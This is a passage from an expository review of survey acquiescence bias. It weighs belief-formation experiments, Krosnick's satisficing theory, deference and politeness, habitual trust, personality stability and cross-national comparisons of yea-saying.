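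Knowles and Condon based their 1999 account of yea-saying on Spinoza's side of this argument. According to *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, they held that people may skip the extra step if they lack the ability or motivation for it. Ability and motivation are also two of Krosnick's conditions, so the two accounts make much the same predictions about who will acquiesce.

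The experiments behind this idea come from Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. They told 35 students that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed each student 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", but the supposed Hopi words were made up. After about two-thirds of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. On some of these trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after it appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the computer asked, for example, whether a twyrin was a doctor, and the student could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

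| Student's later answer | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, correctly called true | 55% | 58% |
| True statement, wrongly called false | 22% | 17% |
| False statement, correctly called false | 55% | 35% |
| False statement, wrongly called true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption damaged memory for false statements only, as Spinoza's theory predicts. The share of false statements that students correctly called false fell by 20 percentage points, while the share they called "true" rose by 12 points and the share they called "no information" or "never seen" rose by 8. The students don't seem to have simply guessed "true" when they were unsure, a possibility that Gilbert and colleagues considered. When the computer asked about statements the students had never seen, they called 8% false and only 3% true.

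However, each student saw only two false statements with an interruption, so the 35% comes from at most 70 answers. The rise from 21% to 33% also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In a second experiment, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real or faked. Interruption again lowered accuracy only for the falsehoods. Correct answers about fake smiles fell from 65% to 35%, while those about real smiles went from 60% to 65%. It made no difference whether the women learned that a smile was fake before or after they saw it.

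The third experiment is closer to a survey because it involved no interruption. Thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then saw true and false statements about it. They judged some statements straight away. They read others as quickly as possible first and judged them about ten seconds later. The quick reading raised correct answers on true statements from 91.6% to 95.9% and lowered them on false statements from 83.1% to 75.5%, so students answered "true" more often for both kinds. Repetition alone can't be the reason, because students who judged a statement twice did better the second time.

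These effects can influence decisions as well as memory. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave people false information about a criminal defendant while a second task distracted some of them. The distracted people tended to believe the information and use it when recommending a sentence.

### What later experiments changed

Nobody knows anything about twyrins or glarks, but survey respondents usually know something about the topic. In *You don't have to believe everything you read* (2008), Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann therefore repeated the interruption experiment with 36 psychology students, using statements about real things. Some statements were about familiar things, such as "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible". Others were obscure, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" and "Toothpaste contains sulphur".

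Interruption reduced correct answers on the obscure false statements from 55% to 45%. On the familiar false statements, correct answers fell only from 83% to 79%. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so there may still be a small effect. Interruption did not affect answers on true statements. In a later experiment, Richter and colleagues asked people only whether individual words were spelled correctly. People had more trouble answering "yes" when the word belonged to a false sentence, which suggests that they had noticed the falsehood without trying to. A recent review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, also argues that people often reject information spontaneously.

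Another challenge is that the original experiments counted right and wrong answers, but a right answer can come from memory or from a lucky guess. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate the two. They showed 208 people 60 claims about made-up brands, such as a jam without additives. Most had a green badge, meaning true, or a red one, meaning false. The rest had no badge because nobody had checked them.

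If people treat everything as true by default, they only need to make a mental note of falsehoods. They should then find it hard to tell a claim with a green badge from an unchecked one, and should remember green badges less well than red ones. Nadarevic and Bell found that people remembered both equally well, whether most of the claims had been true or false. This is good evidence against Spinoza's theory as a description of memory, especially because they registered their predictions and analysis in advance. But they didn't interrupt anybody, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people have no time to finish thinking. The theory still has support, for example in the philosophical essay *Belief*.

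People choose "agree" whether they believe a statement automatically or merely guess that it is true, so for surveys this distinction matters less than how much they know about the subject. If knowledge protects people from agreeing by default, acquiescence should be weak when they know the subject well and strong when they know little about it. The survey evidence mostly fits, with low estimates on personality questionnaires and large gaps on unfamiliar foreign rumours.

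### Evidence that people who cut corners agree more

Krosnick cites research for each of his conditions. For ability, he names seven studies in which people with weaker cognitive skills acquiesced more, and he adds that people who dislike thinking also acquiesce more. Three studies from the 1950s and 1960s found more acquiescence on difficult questions. Research from 1971 found more once respondents were tired, and an experiment from 1941 found more when the instructions encouraged guessing. He also reports more acquiescence by telephone than face to face. The evidence on ability is much broader than the evidence on fatigue.

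According to Krosnick, yea-sayers are also more likely than other people to give every item in a list the same rating, and to choose "no opinion" when a survey offers it. These shortcuts are some of his best evidence that people agree to save effort, because someone who is merely agreeable has no obvious reason to take either one.

Some of the evidence on ability may instead reflect how hard the sentences are to process. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a theory that a statement is harder to check when it conflicts with what a person believes or contains a "not". For an introvert, "I am introverted" is the easiest to answer, followed by "I am extroverted", then "I am not introverted". The hardest is "I am not extroverted", even though it is true of her. In experiments by Swain and colleagues, inconsistent answers became more common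 in that order.

These mistakes can produce either wrong agreement or wrong disagreement. The introvert could mistakenly agree with "I am extroverted" or disagree with "I am not extroverted". So a higher rate of contradictions among people with weaker skills is not enough to show acquiescence.

The finding that people lean towards "agree" when they don't know the answer is also ambiguous. They may be guessing to save effort, or they may have searched their memory and found nothing.

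More recent research has measured ability directly, though not acquiescence. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith analysed the answers of 36,817 people in a British household survey who had also taken tests of memory, arithmetic and verbal fluency. For each extra unit on the combined test score, the odds of being in the tenth of respondents who most often said "don't know" were about a third lower. The odds were about a quarter lower for the tenth who most often chose the midpoint of a scale, and about 8% lower for the tenth who varied their ratings least. These figures allow for education, age, sex, personality and interest in politics.

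Motivation mattered at least as much for some shortcuts. People with no interest in politics had nearly five times the odds of being among the heaviest users of "don't know", compared with people who were very interested. These results support Krosnick's general theory that people take shortcuts when they are less able or less motivated, but they can't show that agreeing is one of those shortcuts. However, Sturgis and Brunton-Smith cite another study that found less acquiescence on political questions among people who were more interested in politics.

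Response times offer a more direct test, because people who skip steps should answer faster. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys*, which used telephone interviews, found that acquiescence influenced quick, spontaneous answers more than slow ones. Speed is an imperfect sign of skipped steps, since people with firm opinions can also answer quickly. But people with firm opinions should be the least prone to acquiescence, so including them among the fast answers would, if anything, make the effect look smaller.

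### Findings that don't fit

An Icelandic study found no effect of difficulty or fatigue on agreement. In *Item-pair measures of acquiescence*, Vésteinsdóttir, Asgeirsdottir and colleagues (2021) analysed 849 students' answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire. They interviewed 12 people about 32 of the items and identified 14 that caused some difficulty, often because of an unfamiliar word. On average, 55.1% of the students agreed with a difficult item and 54.0% with one of the others. Agreement also didn't rise towards the end of the questionnaire.

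This is only weak evidence against the idea that people agree to save effort. A questionnaire of 44 items may be too short to tire anyone. The share of people who agree with an item also depends mostly on its topic, and agreement varied so much between items that the 1.1-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The comparison could easily miss an effect of ordinary size.

The questionnaire in the same study contained 16 pairs of items with opposite implications, and the share of students who agreed with both items in a pair ranged from 4% to 52%. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues asked other students how desirable each trait was. The more desirable the two traits in a pair, the more people claimed both, with a correlation of .75 (.66 when students at a second university did the rating). Much of what looks like acquiescence here may just be people giving themselves two attractive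 qualities. Krosnick's average for agreement with both opposites could include some of this as well, if the studies behind it used such pairs.

Krosnick's account gives ability a large role, but it can accommodate the lack of a link with education in Cruz and colleagues' Bovitz sample, because education is only a rough stand-in for ability. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith report that 59 of 64 earlier studies of satisficing relied on stand-ins such as schooling or age. In their own data, direct tests of ability predicted shortcuts even after they allowed for qualifications. It is harder to explain why people who knew more about politics acquiesced just as much as everyone else, since the claims were about politics and Krosnick counts familiarity with a topic as part of ability.

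The larger gap on Bovitz when people could answer "not sure" is also hard to explain as saving effort, because Krosnick regards a no-opinion option as another shortcut. The effort account could still hold if "not sure" mostly attracted people who would otherwise have said "false". Suppose 4% of people switched from "false" to "not sure" in both versions, with "not sure" counting as half an endorsement. Endorsement would rise by 2 points in the positive-keyed version and fall by 2 in the negative-keyed one, widening the gap by 4 points. That switch would make sense if rejecting a claim takes more work than accepting it. But this is an explanation after the fact, and until somebody tests it, the result counts against the idea that people agree simply to save effort.

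Two studies, from 1961 and 1988, found that acquiescence was no more common among people who considered the topic less important, had weaker feelings about it or were less confident of their opinion. Krosnick himself calls this finding inconsistent with his account. The 1988 study, by Krosnick and Schuman, also found that these people were no more likely to favour an answer because of its place in the list, an effect Krosnick also attributes to satisficing. So his prediction about motivation failed for both effects.

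Krosnick's account could still be right. People who don't care about an issue are more likely to say they have no opinion, which may remove some of the people most likely to agree from the count. A person can also care about abortion and still be bored by the fortieth question about it. And the study of political interest that Sturgis and Brunton-Smith cite points the other way. Still, caring about the topic is one of the motives Krosnick names, and if it makes no difference, his account becomes harder to test. Fatigue is a poor substitute because there is much less evidence for it.

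Money should also motivate people, but Hill and Roberts found gaps about as large on factual questions when they paid for correct answers. This is hard to reconcile with strong satisficing, because payment would give people who had been skipping the search of memory a reason to do it. Ignorance fits the result better, since paying people doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Krosnick's definition of ability covers a lack of knowledge, but a person who searches her memory and finds nothing isn't saving effort, so saving effort can't explain why she would still rather say yes than no.

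## Do people agree out of deference to the questioner?

Sociologists explain the lean towards "yes", which effort doesn't account for, as deference to the questioner. The person asking the questions often has more education and a better job than the person answering them. Krosnick summarises the idea this way: respondents who look up to the interviewer or the researcher may endorse whatever that person seems to be asserting, out of courtesy and respect. These respondents may have thought hard about the question and formed an opinion, but kept it to themselves.

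Krosnick traces the deference explanation to papers by Lenski and Leggett (1960) and Carr (1971). Lenski and Leggett expected low-status people to defer to middle-class interviewers, so they asked a cross-section of Detroit residents whether they agreed with two contradictory statements, placed far apart in the interview. Nearly 8% agreed with both. Lenski and Leggett took this as a warning about questionnaires such as the F-scale, a measure of authoritarianism on which people with less schooling had scored high.

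The 8% figure is small beside the 22% that Krosnick reports as the average for agreeing with both a statement and its reversal. But a citywide average can hide a large effect in one group. If everyone who agreed with both statements had come from the poorest quarter of the sample, nearly a third of that quarter would have contradicted themselves. A bigger problem is that we can't tell from a contradiction why someone agreed. Some of the 8% may have been tired or confused, and since the interviewers were middle-class, the result can't show whether people would have disagreed more freely with an interviewer of their own class.

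Javeline (1999), in *Response Effects in Polite Cultures*, tested for acquiescence in Kazakhstan. As the title suggests, she was concerned with politeness, which doesn't require one person to rank above the other. Researchers often use "deference" for both politeness and yielding to someone of higher rank, and sometimes for a third thing that has little to do with manners.

### Respect, politeness and trust in the statement

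If people acquiesce out of respect for status, the effect should grow with the status gap between questioner and respondent and disappear between equals. A cleaner might defer to a university lecturer who comes to the door with a questionnaire, but not the reverse. The effect should also weaken without an interviewer, although people could still defer to the university or government department named at the top of the form.

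Politeness applies between equals too. When a friend says that a film was good, "yes, wasn't it?" is an easier reply than "no". Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, add that respondents may expect agreement to make the interview go more smoothly. They also suggest that politeness and laziness can work together. A person who doesn't want to think about a question may not want the interviewer to notice, and a positive answer attracts no attention. That would give people saving effort a reason to prefer "agree" to "disagree". Politeness should matter much less when people answer alone, because there is nobody to be polite to.

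The remaining possibility is that people find the statement more credible because a researcher wrote it. Someone who reads that the director of the FBI alerted Congress on October 28th may not remember the event, but may reasonably think that nobody would make up such a precise date. She now thinks the statement is probably true, so she isn't hiding a different opinion when she agrees with it.

A little arithmetic shows when this reasoning would change an answer. Suppose people assume that a survey is twice as likely to contain a true statement as a false one. Seeing a claim in a survey should then double the odds they give it. Someone who had thought it 50% likely now has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and answers "true". Someone who had thought it 20% likely moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, and still answers "false". Anyone who started above one-third will say "true". The same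 goes for the negative-keyed version, so people whose confidence in the original claim was between one-third and two-thirds will say "true" to whichever version they see. Hence:

*wording gap = share of people whose confidence lies between 1/3 and 2/3*

The gap can be enormous for a rumour that almost nobody has heard of, but there is hardly any gap when almost everybody has made up their mind. An interviewer's presence makes no difference, because the inference is about whoever wrote the statement.

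This fits several results from Hill and Roberts better than courtesy does. It would explain why their gaps were so much larger on unfamiliar claims than on famous false stories, and why offering money for correct answers didn't shrink them, even though people who agreed with false claims just to be polite would have lost money.

The inference can't be the whole explanation, though. A researcher doesn't know whether a stranger enjoys socializing, so the inference gives respondents no reason to agree with both "I enjoy socializing" and its opposite. It also doesn't explain why some people guess "agree" when there is no statement at all.

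Some evidence suggests that respondents look for hints about what researchers think, but it comes from other features of questionnaires. Krosnick reports that people sometimes read meaning into the numbers on a rating scale. They may take a scale from 0 to 10 to measure how much of one quality something has, and a scale from −5 to +5 to run between two opposites, so changing the numbers can change the answers. In experiments he and colleagues published in 1990, people gave more weight to information that came later in a question, apparently because they assumed that researchers start with background and then get to what matters. Krosnick explains this as a desire to conform to the researcher's beliefs, which would make the effect partly inference and partly deference.

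People also give opinions about things that don't exist. They may assume that nobody would ask about an imaginary law, but Krosnick suggests that they don't want to look uninformed. Offering a "no opinion" answer makes such opinions considerably rarer, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Do people of lower status agree more?

If respect for status causes acquiescence, people of lower status should acquiesce more. Krosnick cites four studies that found this, including the one in Detroit, and four that did not. A tally like this can mislead, because a small study may miss a real effect. But even the studies that found a link give the deference explanation little support, because people of lower status have usually had less schooling, and Krosnick's theory of effort also predicts more acquiescence among people who find the questions harder.

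Varying the status of the interviewer would be more informative. Researchers can't assign respondents to a social class, but they can assign them interviewers at random. If respondents agreed more with interviewers who seemed important than with those who seemed ordinary, their own schooling couldn't explain the difference, because it would be the same on average in both groups.

Another test is whether people who acquiesce on questionnaires also defer to others in general. Some early studies found that they were more likely to adopt other people's views and comply with their requests, but according to Krosnick, a larger number found no such link. This is evidence against the idea that agreeing with survey statements is part of a general tendency to defer.

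High regard for the questioner may even reduce acquiescence. Robling, Ingledew and colleagues (2010), in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research*, propose as a hypothesis to test that patients who respect the doctor or nurse asking them to join a study may take its questions more seriously and answer more carefully. They also cite a review in which patients gave less critical answers about their health care when surveyed where they were being treated. Neither point is about acquiescence as such, since a patient who praises the clinic is responding to the content of the question. But together they suggest that respect can make people both more careful and less frank, so its overall effect on agreement is hard to predict.

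### What happens when an interviewer suggests an answer

The experiment by Conrad and colleagues shows how readily people accept suggestions about what they have just been thinking, which they should know better than anyone. Before using a survey, researchers often test the questions in long interviews and ask people how they understood each one. Some interviewers ask open questions, and others suggest an interpretation for the respondent to confirm or deny.

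Conrad and colleagues randomly assigned people to one kind of interview or the other. The 45 questions came from a draft survey on Latino health, and one asked how important it was that people be judged by their own actions, not their relatives'. In the open version, the interviewer then asked who the respondent had pictured doing the judging. In the other, the interviewer asked, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" The researchers deliberately chose interpretations they thought few people would reach on their own.

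The researchers analysed 67 of the 123 interviews, 41 with suggestions and 26 without. People were over five times more likely to confirm the unlikely reading when the interviewer suggested it than to volunteer it when asked the open question. Those asked the open question were over four times more likely to offer some other reading. The effects were larger among people with less education, as the researchers had predicted, and among younger people, contrary to their prediction.

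Some of the difference probably comes from memory. As Conrad and colleagues acknowledge, recognizing a thought that somebody else describes is easier than recalling it unprompted. A respondent might have vaguely thought of strangers as well as neighbours and cousins, but mentioned only the cousins. So a fivefold difference doesn't mean that four out of five confirmations were false.

The experiment also does not show why people agreed. Respondents could have said yes to be pleasant, to get on to the next question, or because they took the suggestion as a clue to what the survey question meant. They sat across a table from an interviewer and received $50 for coming, so they had good reason to be agreeable. An anonymous questionnaire might not produce the same result.

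### Face to face, by telephone and by post

If people agree out of courtesy to an interviewer, they should agree more in person than over the telephone. In person, they can see her clothes and expression, and they may be hosting her in their home.

Most of the comparisons found more acquiescence by telephone than face to face, the opposite of what the deference account predicts. Robling and colleagues cite a study by Jordan and colleagues that found this, and work by Holbrook and colleagues that found it in two separate surveys. But they also cite a review by de Leeuw that found no difference between telephone, face-to-face and postal surveys. Krosnick lists a 1992 study by Calsyn and colleagues both among those that found more acquiescence by telephone and among those that found no link with social status, so it fits the deference account poorly on both counts.

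The effort account is easy to explain, but the evidence for its proposed mechanisms is thin. Silence is uncomfortable on the telephone, so interviewers tend to go faster, and respondents may be cooking or minding children while they talk. Interviewers also can't see when someone is losing interest, so they can't do much about it. Krosnick adds that people probably feel more accountable for their answers face to face. However, Robling and colleagues note that Tourangeau and colleagues left pace out of their own model of survey methods because too little research supported it.

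A defender of deference could reply that people find it easier to disagree with an interviewer they have met, since a friendly visitor is less intimidating than an official-sounding stranger on the telephone. People might also say "yes" out of politeness, to avoid uncomfortable silences. These replies are plausible, but anyone who makes them has to give up the simple prediction that a more visible interviewer produces more deference. If both more and less acquiescence by telephone would support the account, comparing telephone and face-to-face interviews can't test it.

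Robling and colleagues report that telephone interviews can also increase social desirability bias. They describe an experiment by Jäckle and colleagues that compared telephone and face-to-face interviews, with and without cards showing the possible answers. The differences came from people wanting to look good, not from people taking shortcuts. So a telephone interview isn't necessarily less social than a face-to-face one, and someone who is anxious to impress a caller may also be anxious to agree with her.

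People who answer by telephone can also differ from those who answer at home. In Australian health surveys that Robling and colleagues cite, the two groups differed in education, employment and occupation. Unless researchers assign people to a method at random, such differences could explain some of the extra acquiescence by telephone.

None of these replies explains de Leeuw's finding that people agree no less in postal surveys, which have no interviewer, than in interviews. People do adjust what they say to the person in front of them when the truth might embarrass them. Jones and Forrest, for example, found that women reported more abortions when they filled in the answers themselves than when they spoke to an interviewer. If agreeing were mainly a courtesy to the interviewer, people should agree less in postal surveys too.

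Acquiescence also persists online, where people answer anonymously and may never learn who wrote the questions. On Bovitz, the better of the two panels that Cruz and colleagues used, attentive people still had a wording gap of about 5 points. Courtesy towards an interviewer can't explain this gap. People might conceivably be polite to a website. Robling and colleagues mention an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which a human-like computer interface drew more socially desirable answers than plain text did, but other researchers have found little sign of this effect, and an ordinary survey page is plain text.

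The online evidence leaves open whether interviewers increase agreement. Conrad and colleagues say researchers see acquiescence mainly when an interviewer asks the questions, and the older studies that Krosnick averaged found gaps of 10 to 12 points, twice the gap on Bovitz. Courtesy might explain the difference, but so might changes in the topics, the decades and the people. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to respond to the same pairs of opposite statements either alone or with an interviewer.

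### Trusting people and yea-saying

One version of the deference account applies even without an interviewer. Posten and Steinmetz (2022), in *Who's a yea-sayer?*, propose that people who habitually trust others are more inclined to say yes, even to a questioner they will never meet. They give two reasons. Trusting people want to get on with others, and agreeing is about the only way to show it when the other person is remote and unknown. They also tend to look for information that fits what they have just heard, while suspicious people look for what might be wrong with it.

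Researchers tested the idea in six studies. The table shows the correlations between trust and agreement, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Participants | What counted as agreeing | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| 76,523 people in 51 countries (World Values Survey) | Higher answers, averaged over 144 questions | .25 |
| 201 online workers | Agreeing with statements about their own independence and their ties to others | .27 |
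| 200 online workers | Agreeing with the same statements about "the average American" | .31 |
| 200 online workers | Saying that writers of ten film reviews deserved a $5 bonus | .13 (not significant) |
| 218 online workers | Keeping the advertisement assigned by default instead of switching | .17 |
| 242 people on a German campus | Agreeing with 20 quiz statements that a named student had endorsed | .16 |

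Posten and Steinmetz put the average correlation between trust and agreement at .194, slightly below the average of the six figures in the table. Squaring that gives .038, so trust would account for about 4% of the variation in how much people agree. As predicted, more trusting people tended to agree more in all six studies. In the largest study, this was true within countries, but countries with higher average trust did not show significantly more agreement. The correlations were weaker when people made choices or judged particular claims than when they filled in ordinary questionnaires.

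None of the six studies compares a statement with its exact opposite, so a high score could reflect what people really think. Trusting people may well be happier and more interested in politics, and the World Values Survey asks about both. Posten and Steinmetz acknowledge that this study can't separate a real link from acquiescence. They tried to solve the problem by asking about the average American, on the assumption that the answers wouldn't reveal anything about the respondent. But one of the statements was that the average American values harmony within their group, and somebody who thinks most people are honest will probably think well of the average American too. The correlation was higher for the statements about ties to others (.33) than for those about independence (.20).

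The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a person who agrees with everything will agree that other people are trustworthy. Three of the studies measured trust with eight statements, five expressing trust and three expressing distrust. If a yea-sayer's answers are all one point too high, the trust statements add five points to her total and the distrust statements subtract three, so her average is a quarter of a point too high. That distortion is modest, but it would be a full point in the study of default advertisements, which used six statements that all favoured trust.

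In Posten and Steinmetz's study, participants chose between two advertisements that they knew only by number, such as 392 and 576, and keeping the default took as many clicks as switching. For each extra point on the five-point trust scale, the odds of switching were about 40% lower. This study is the hardest to explain by what people believed, unless trusting people took the default as a recommendation, as Posten and Steinmetz think they did. If so, they were inferring the questioner's intentions, much like the person who assumes that a researcher wouldn't invent a date.

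The German study is the only one that varied how trustworthy the source appeared. Half the participants read quiz statements endorsed by a student with a typically German name, and half read statements endorsed by a student with a typically Arabic name. Participants rated the German names as more trustworthy (6.6 against 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10), but they did not agree more often with students who had German names. Participants who rated their own student's name higher did agree more, but they gave that rating after judging the statements, so agreeing with the student could have made the name seem more trustworthy. All 20 statements were true, so people who knew the answers would have looked like yea-sayers.

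Agreement did not differ between the names, which Posten and Steinmetz interpret as evidence that habitual trust works the same way whoever is asking. The result also counts against deference, because deferential people should have agreed more when the source was more trusted. But the experiment may have missed such an effect, since a one-point difference in trust multiplied by a small effect on agreement would be very hard to detect with 242 people.

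Even if trusting people do acquiesce more, it isn't clear that they are deferring. Posten and Steinmetz suggested two reasons, a wish to get on with others and a habit of looking for information that fits a statement, but did not test which was at work. The wish to get on with others would support the deference account. The habit would fit the effort account just as well, because Krosnick also uses it to explain why people who stop thinking early tend to agree.

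They suggest testing this more directly by varying the signs of trustworthiness that often appear on survey invitations, such as university logos and researchers' titles. Researchers could tell half of an anonymous sample that the survey comes from a famous university and the other half that it comes from an unknown company, then randomly assign positive-keyed and negative-keyed versions within each half. If people defer to the questioner, or assume that a respected institution checks its facts, the gap between the two versions should be larger under the famous name. The effort account predicts a smaller gap, if anything, because Krosnick reports that people give fewer "no opinion" answers when a survey has a prestigious sponsor, which he takes as a sign that they are trying harder.

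## Do personality and culture explain who agrees?

Psychologists have usually explained acquiescence by personality. Krosnick describes their view as being that some people are agreeable in all their dealings with others, because of their upbringing and perhaps partly because of their genes, and so they also tend to agree with survey statements. Researchers who compare countries make a similar argument about whole populations. In countries where people learn to keep conversation pleasant and avoid contradicting anyone, they may also tick "agree" more often.

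The personality and cultural explanations both treat acquiescence as a habitual response style. If so, people who agree too much today should do so again next year, on another topic and in another format.

### Do the same people keep agreeing?

Krosnick reports that people's tendency to agree with a large set of statements on diverse topics has an average reliability of .65. Reliability is roughly the correlation we would expect between people's agreement scores on this set and their scores on another, equally long set of similar statements. A reliability of 0 would mean no consistent tendency to agree, and 1 would mean a perfectly consistent one.

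| What researchers compared | Average correlation | Above-average yea-sayers who would be above average again |
|---|---|---|
| The same people one month apart | .75 | 77% |
| The same people four months apart | .67 | 73% |
| The same people four years apart | .35 | 61% |
| Two sets of agree-disagree questions | .34 | 61% |
| Two sets of true-false questions | .37 | 62% |
| Two sets of yes-no questions | .16 | 55% |
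| Agree-disagree and true-false questions | .36 | 62% |
| Agree-disagree and yes-no questions | .24 | 58% |
| True-false and yes-no questions | .21 | 57% |

(The last column converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Pure chance would give 50%.)

Yea-saying is fairly stable over a few months, but it poorly predicts who will do it again four years later. Krosnick concludes that the disposition is less stable than some other parts of personality. Even the one-month figure may be too high. If people saw the same statements twice, they probably held the same opinions both times, and those opinions would count towards the yea-saying score unless the statements were balanced.

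People's tendency to agree is also more consistent across statements that are close together in a questionnaire than across statements far apart. Krosnick takes this as a sign of a passing state, such as a mood. Someone who is tired or cheerful on page two may no longer be by page nine, whereas a personality trait wouldn't change in twenty minutes.

Correlations between different sets of questions suggest that a general disposition to agree explains at most about a third of the differences in people's scores on agree-disagree questions, and a sixth on yes-no questions. These figures are the correlations themselves, which equal the share explained if the disposition is the only thing two sets have in common and affects both equally. The true shares may be lower, because a passing mood also makes answers given on the same day more alike.

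But a general tendency to agree explains very little about why someone agreed with a particular statement. A set of 50 statements can reach a reliability of .65 even if the average correlation between single statements is only about .04, because a faint tendency adds up over 50 answers while random variation cancels out.

### The argument that acquiescence is a myth

In 1965 the psychologist Rorer called acquiescence a myth. According to *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), critics like him relied mainly on the finding that different measures of acquiescence often barely correlate. If one questionnaire identifies Anna as a yea-sayer and another identifies Ben instead, it is hard to believe that either measures a trait.

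However, low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because chance can obscure a faint tendency in a short measure. In the example with 50 statements, two sets of ten statements each would correlate at only about .27, in the middle of the range Krosnick reports, even though the same tendency affects every answer.

Bentler, Jackson and Messick replied to Rorer in *Identification of Content and Style* (1971). Plieninger and Heck explain that the three distinguished agreeing with every statement from accepting every description of oneself. A person with the second habit says yes to "happy" and "sad", but no to "not happy" and "not sad". She would seem consistent to a researcher who pairs "happy" with "not happy", but would seem a yea-sayer to one who pairs "happy" with "sad". Two measures might therefore give different results because they detect different habits, rather than because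 no habit exists.

Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, writes that early researchers saw acquiescence as a consistent difference between people in how likely they are to agree with items they don't know how to answer. By that definition, a person could have a strong tendency to agree with statements about foreign politics but never show it on a questionnaire about her own habits, because she usually knows the answers.

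Newer research hasn't settled how stable the tendency is. Plieninger and Heck cite studies by Weijters and colleagues, among others, that found it relatively stable across topics and over months or even years, and one by Ferrando and colleagues that found rather low consistency. They report that researchers now seem to agree that people answer mainly on content and, to a smaller degree, out of acquiescence. So Rorer was wrong if he meant that the effect doesn't exist, but he was right to doubt that a single questionnaire can reliably identify yea-sayers.

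### Which personality?

Krosnick reports that people who acquiesce tend to be extraverted, cooperative and sensitive to others, and to think that outside forces control their lives, but none of these links is especially strong. The link with habitual trust is similarly modest, at about .19. These links may all be partly circular, because people who acquiesce will also agree with statements such as "I am outgoing".

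The idea that acquiescence is partly genetic has little support so far. *Heritability of acquiescence bias and item keying response style* reports that acquiescence was not heritable in answers to the HEXACO, a common personality questionnaire, although the tendency to answer reversed items differently from the rest was heritable. Acquiescence could still be a trait that people acquire through upbringing, and a noisy measure can hide a small genetic influence.

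*Response Styles and Personality Traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, avoided the circularity by measuring personality with a forced-choice questionnaire, which doesn't ask people whether they agree with a statement. The questionnaire covered 32 traits, and 113,480 working adults in 39 countries had taken it. The researchers measured acquiescence by counting how often people in each country chose "agree" in six rounds of an international survey. Countries that scored high in one round tended to score high in the others, and the six rounds together had a reliability of .85. But acquiescence had no significant link with any of the 32 traits.

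Some populations choose "agree" more than others, year after year, and these personality traits don't explain why. But the result concerns averages for whole countries, so it could miss a link between individuals. It also depends on how researchers measure acquiescence. He and colleagues left out "strongly agree" to avoid confusing acquiescence with a preference for extreme answers. Their scores correlated at only about .65 with scores that included it, and they suspect that scoring choices like this explain why they couldn't reproduce earlier findings. For example, they found more acquiescence in countries with higher average conscientiousness, while an earlier study had found less.

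### Why a country's average is hard to interpret

Suppose that 70% of people in country A agree that a small child is likely to suffer if the mother works, compared with 50% in country B. People in A may be more worried about working mothers. The translators may have written "may suffer" in A's language, which is easier to agree with. People in A may never have thought about the question, or they may agree with most statements.

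Researchers try to separate these explanations by adding an opposite statement, such as that small children do just as well if the mother works. Half the people in B reject that too, so B's answers are consistent. A's answers would depend on why people there agreed with the original statement.

| Why people in A agree more | Agree that the child suffers | Reject the opposite | Belief and *d* from the averaging formula |
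|---|---|---|---|
| They hold the view | 70% | 70% | 70% and 0 |
| They have a style of agreeing | 70% | 30% | 50% and 20 |
| The topic is unfamiliar, so they accept what they read | 70% | 30% | 50% and 20 |
| The first statement is milder in their language | 70% | 50% | 60% and 10 |

The opposite statement is less useful for distinguishing a style of agreeing from a faulty translation. The faulty translation makes people in A look slightly more traditional and slightly more acquiescent than they are. Using many pairs of statements helps, because translation errors should raise agreement in some pairs and lower it in others, while a style of agreeing always raises it.

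Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar topics if researchers from one country write the whole questionnaire about their own concerns, as with the American rumours that Hill and Roberts used in China.

Two statements can also be opposites in one country but not in another. *Clusters of cultures* (van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, 2016) grouped European countries by how people's answers to questions about family and gender were related. It found four groups of countries that understood the questions differently, and an answer that counted as egalitarian in one culture could mean the opposite in another. For example, people in one country may think a woman has to choose between a job and a home, while people elsewhere don't. Agreeing with a statement in favour of each would be a contradiction only in the first country.

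To remove acquiescence, van Vlimmeren and colleagues assumed that it shifts every answer equally and is unrelated to people's opinions on family life. This adjustment changed how the countries compared. But the second assumption is doubtful, because other research has found that conservative people acquiesce more.

### Corruption, collectivism and democracy

The best-known European comparison is *Acquiescence response styles* (2017), by Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak. They analysed answers from almost 40,000 people in 20 countries and tested several explanations at once. They looked at each country's wealth, corruption and collectivism (how far a culture puts the group before the individual), as well as each person's age, gender, education and conservatism.

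In their abstract, they attribute 15% of the variance in acquiescence to differences between countries in corruption and collectivism. Rammstedt gives more detailed figures in a later presentation, *Quality of survey responses*, which show that 15% is the share for all differences between countries, whatever their cause. The full model explained 74% of that share, or about 11% of the total variance. It also explained about 10% of the differences between individuals, which is another 8% of the total, leaving roughly four-fifths unexplained.

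Corruption was the strongest predictor and accounted for 47% of the differences between countries, compared with 19% for collectivism and nothing for wealth. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added. They also come from only about 20 countries, and corrupt countries differ from less corrupt ones in many other ways.

Rammstedt and colleagues measured acquiescence by averaging people's answers to six pairs of supposedly opposite items from the European Social Survey. One pair said that a country is better off if almost everyone shares the same customs and traditions, and that it is better off with a variety of religions. A person could sincerely agree with both. If more people hold both views in some countries than in others, that will look like a difference in acquiescence. The other five pairs should reduce the error, but only if they are better opposites.

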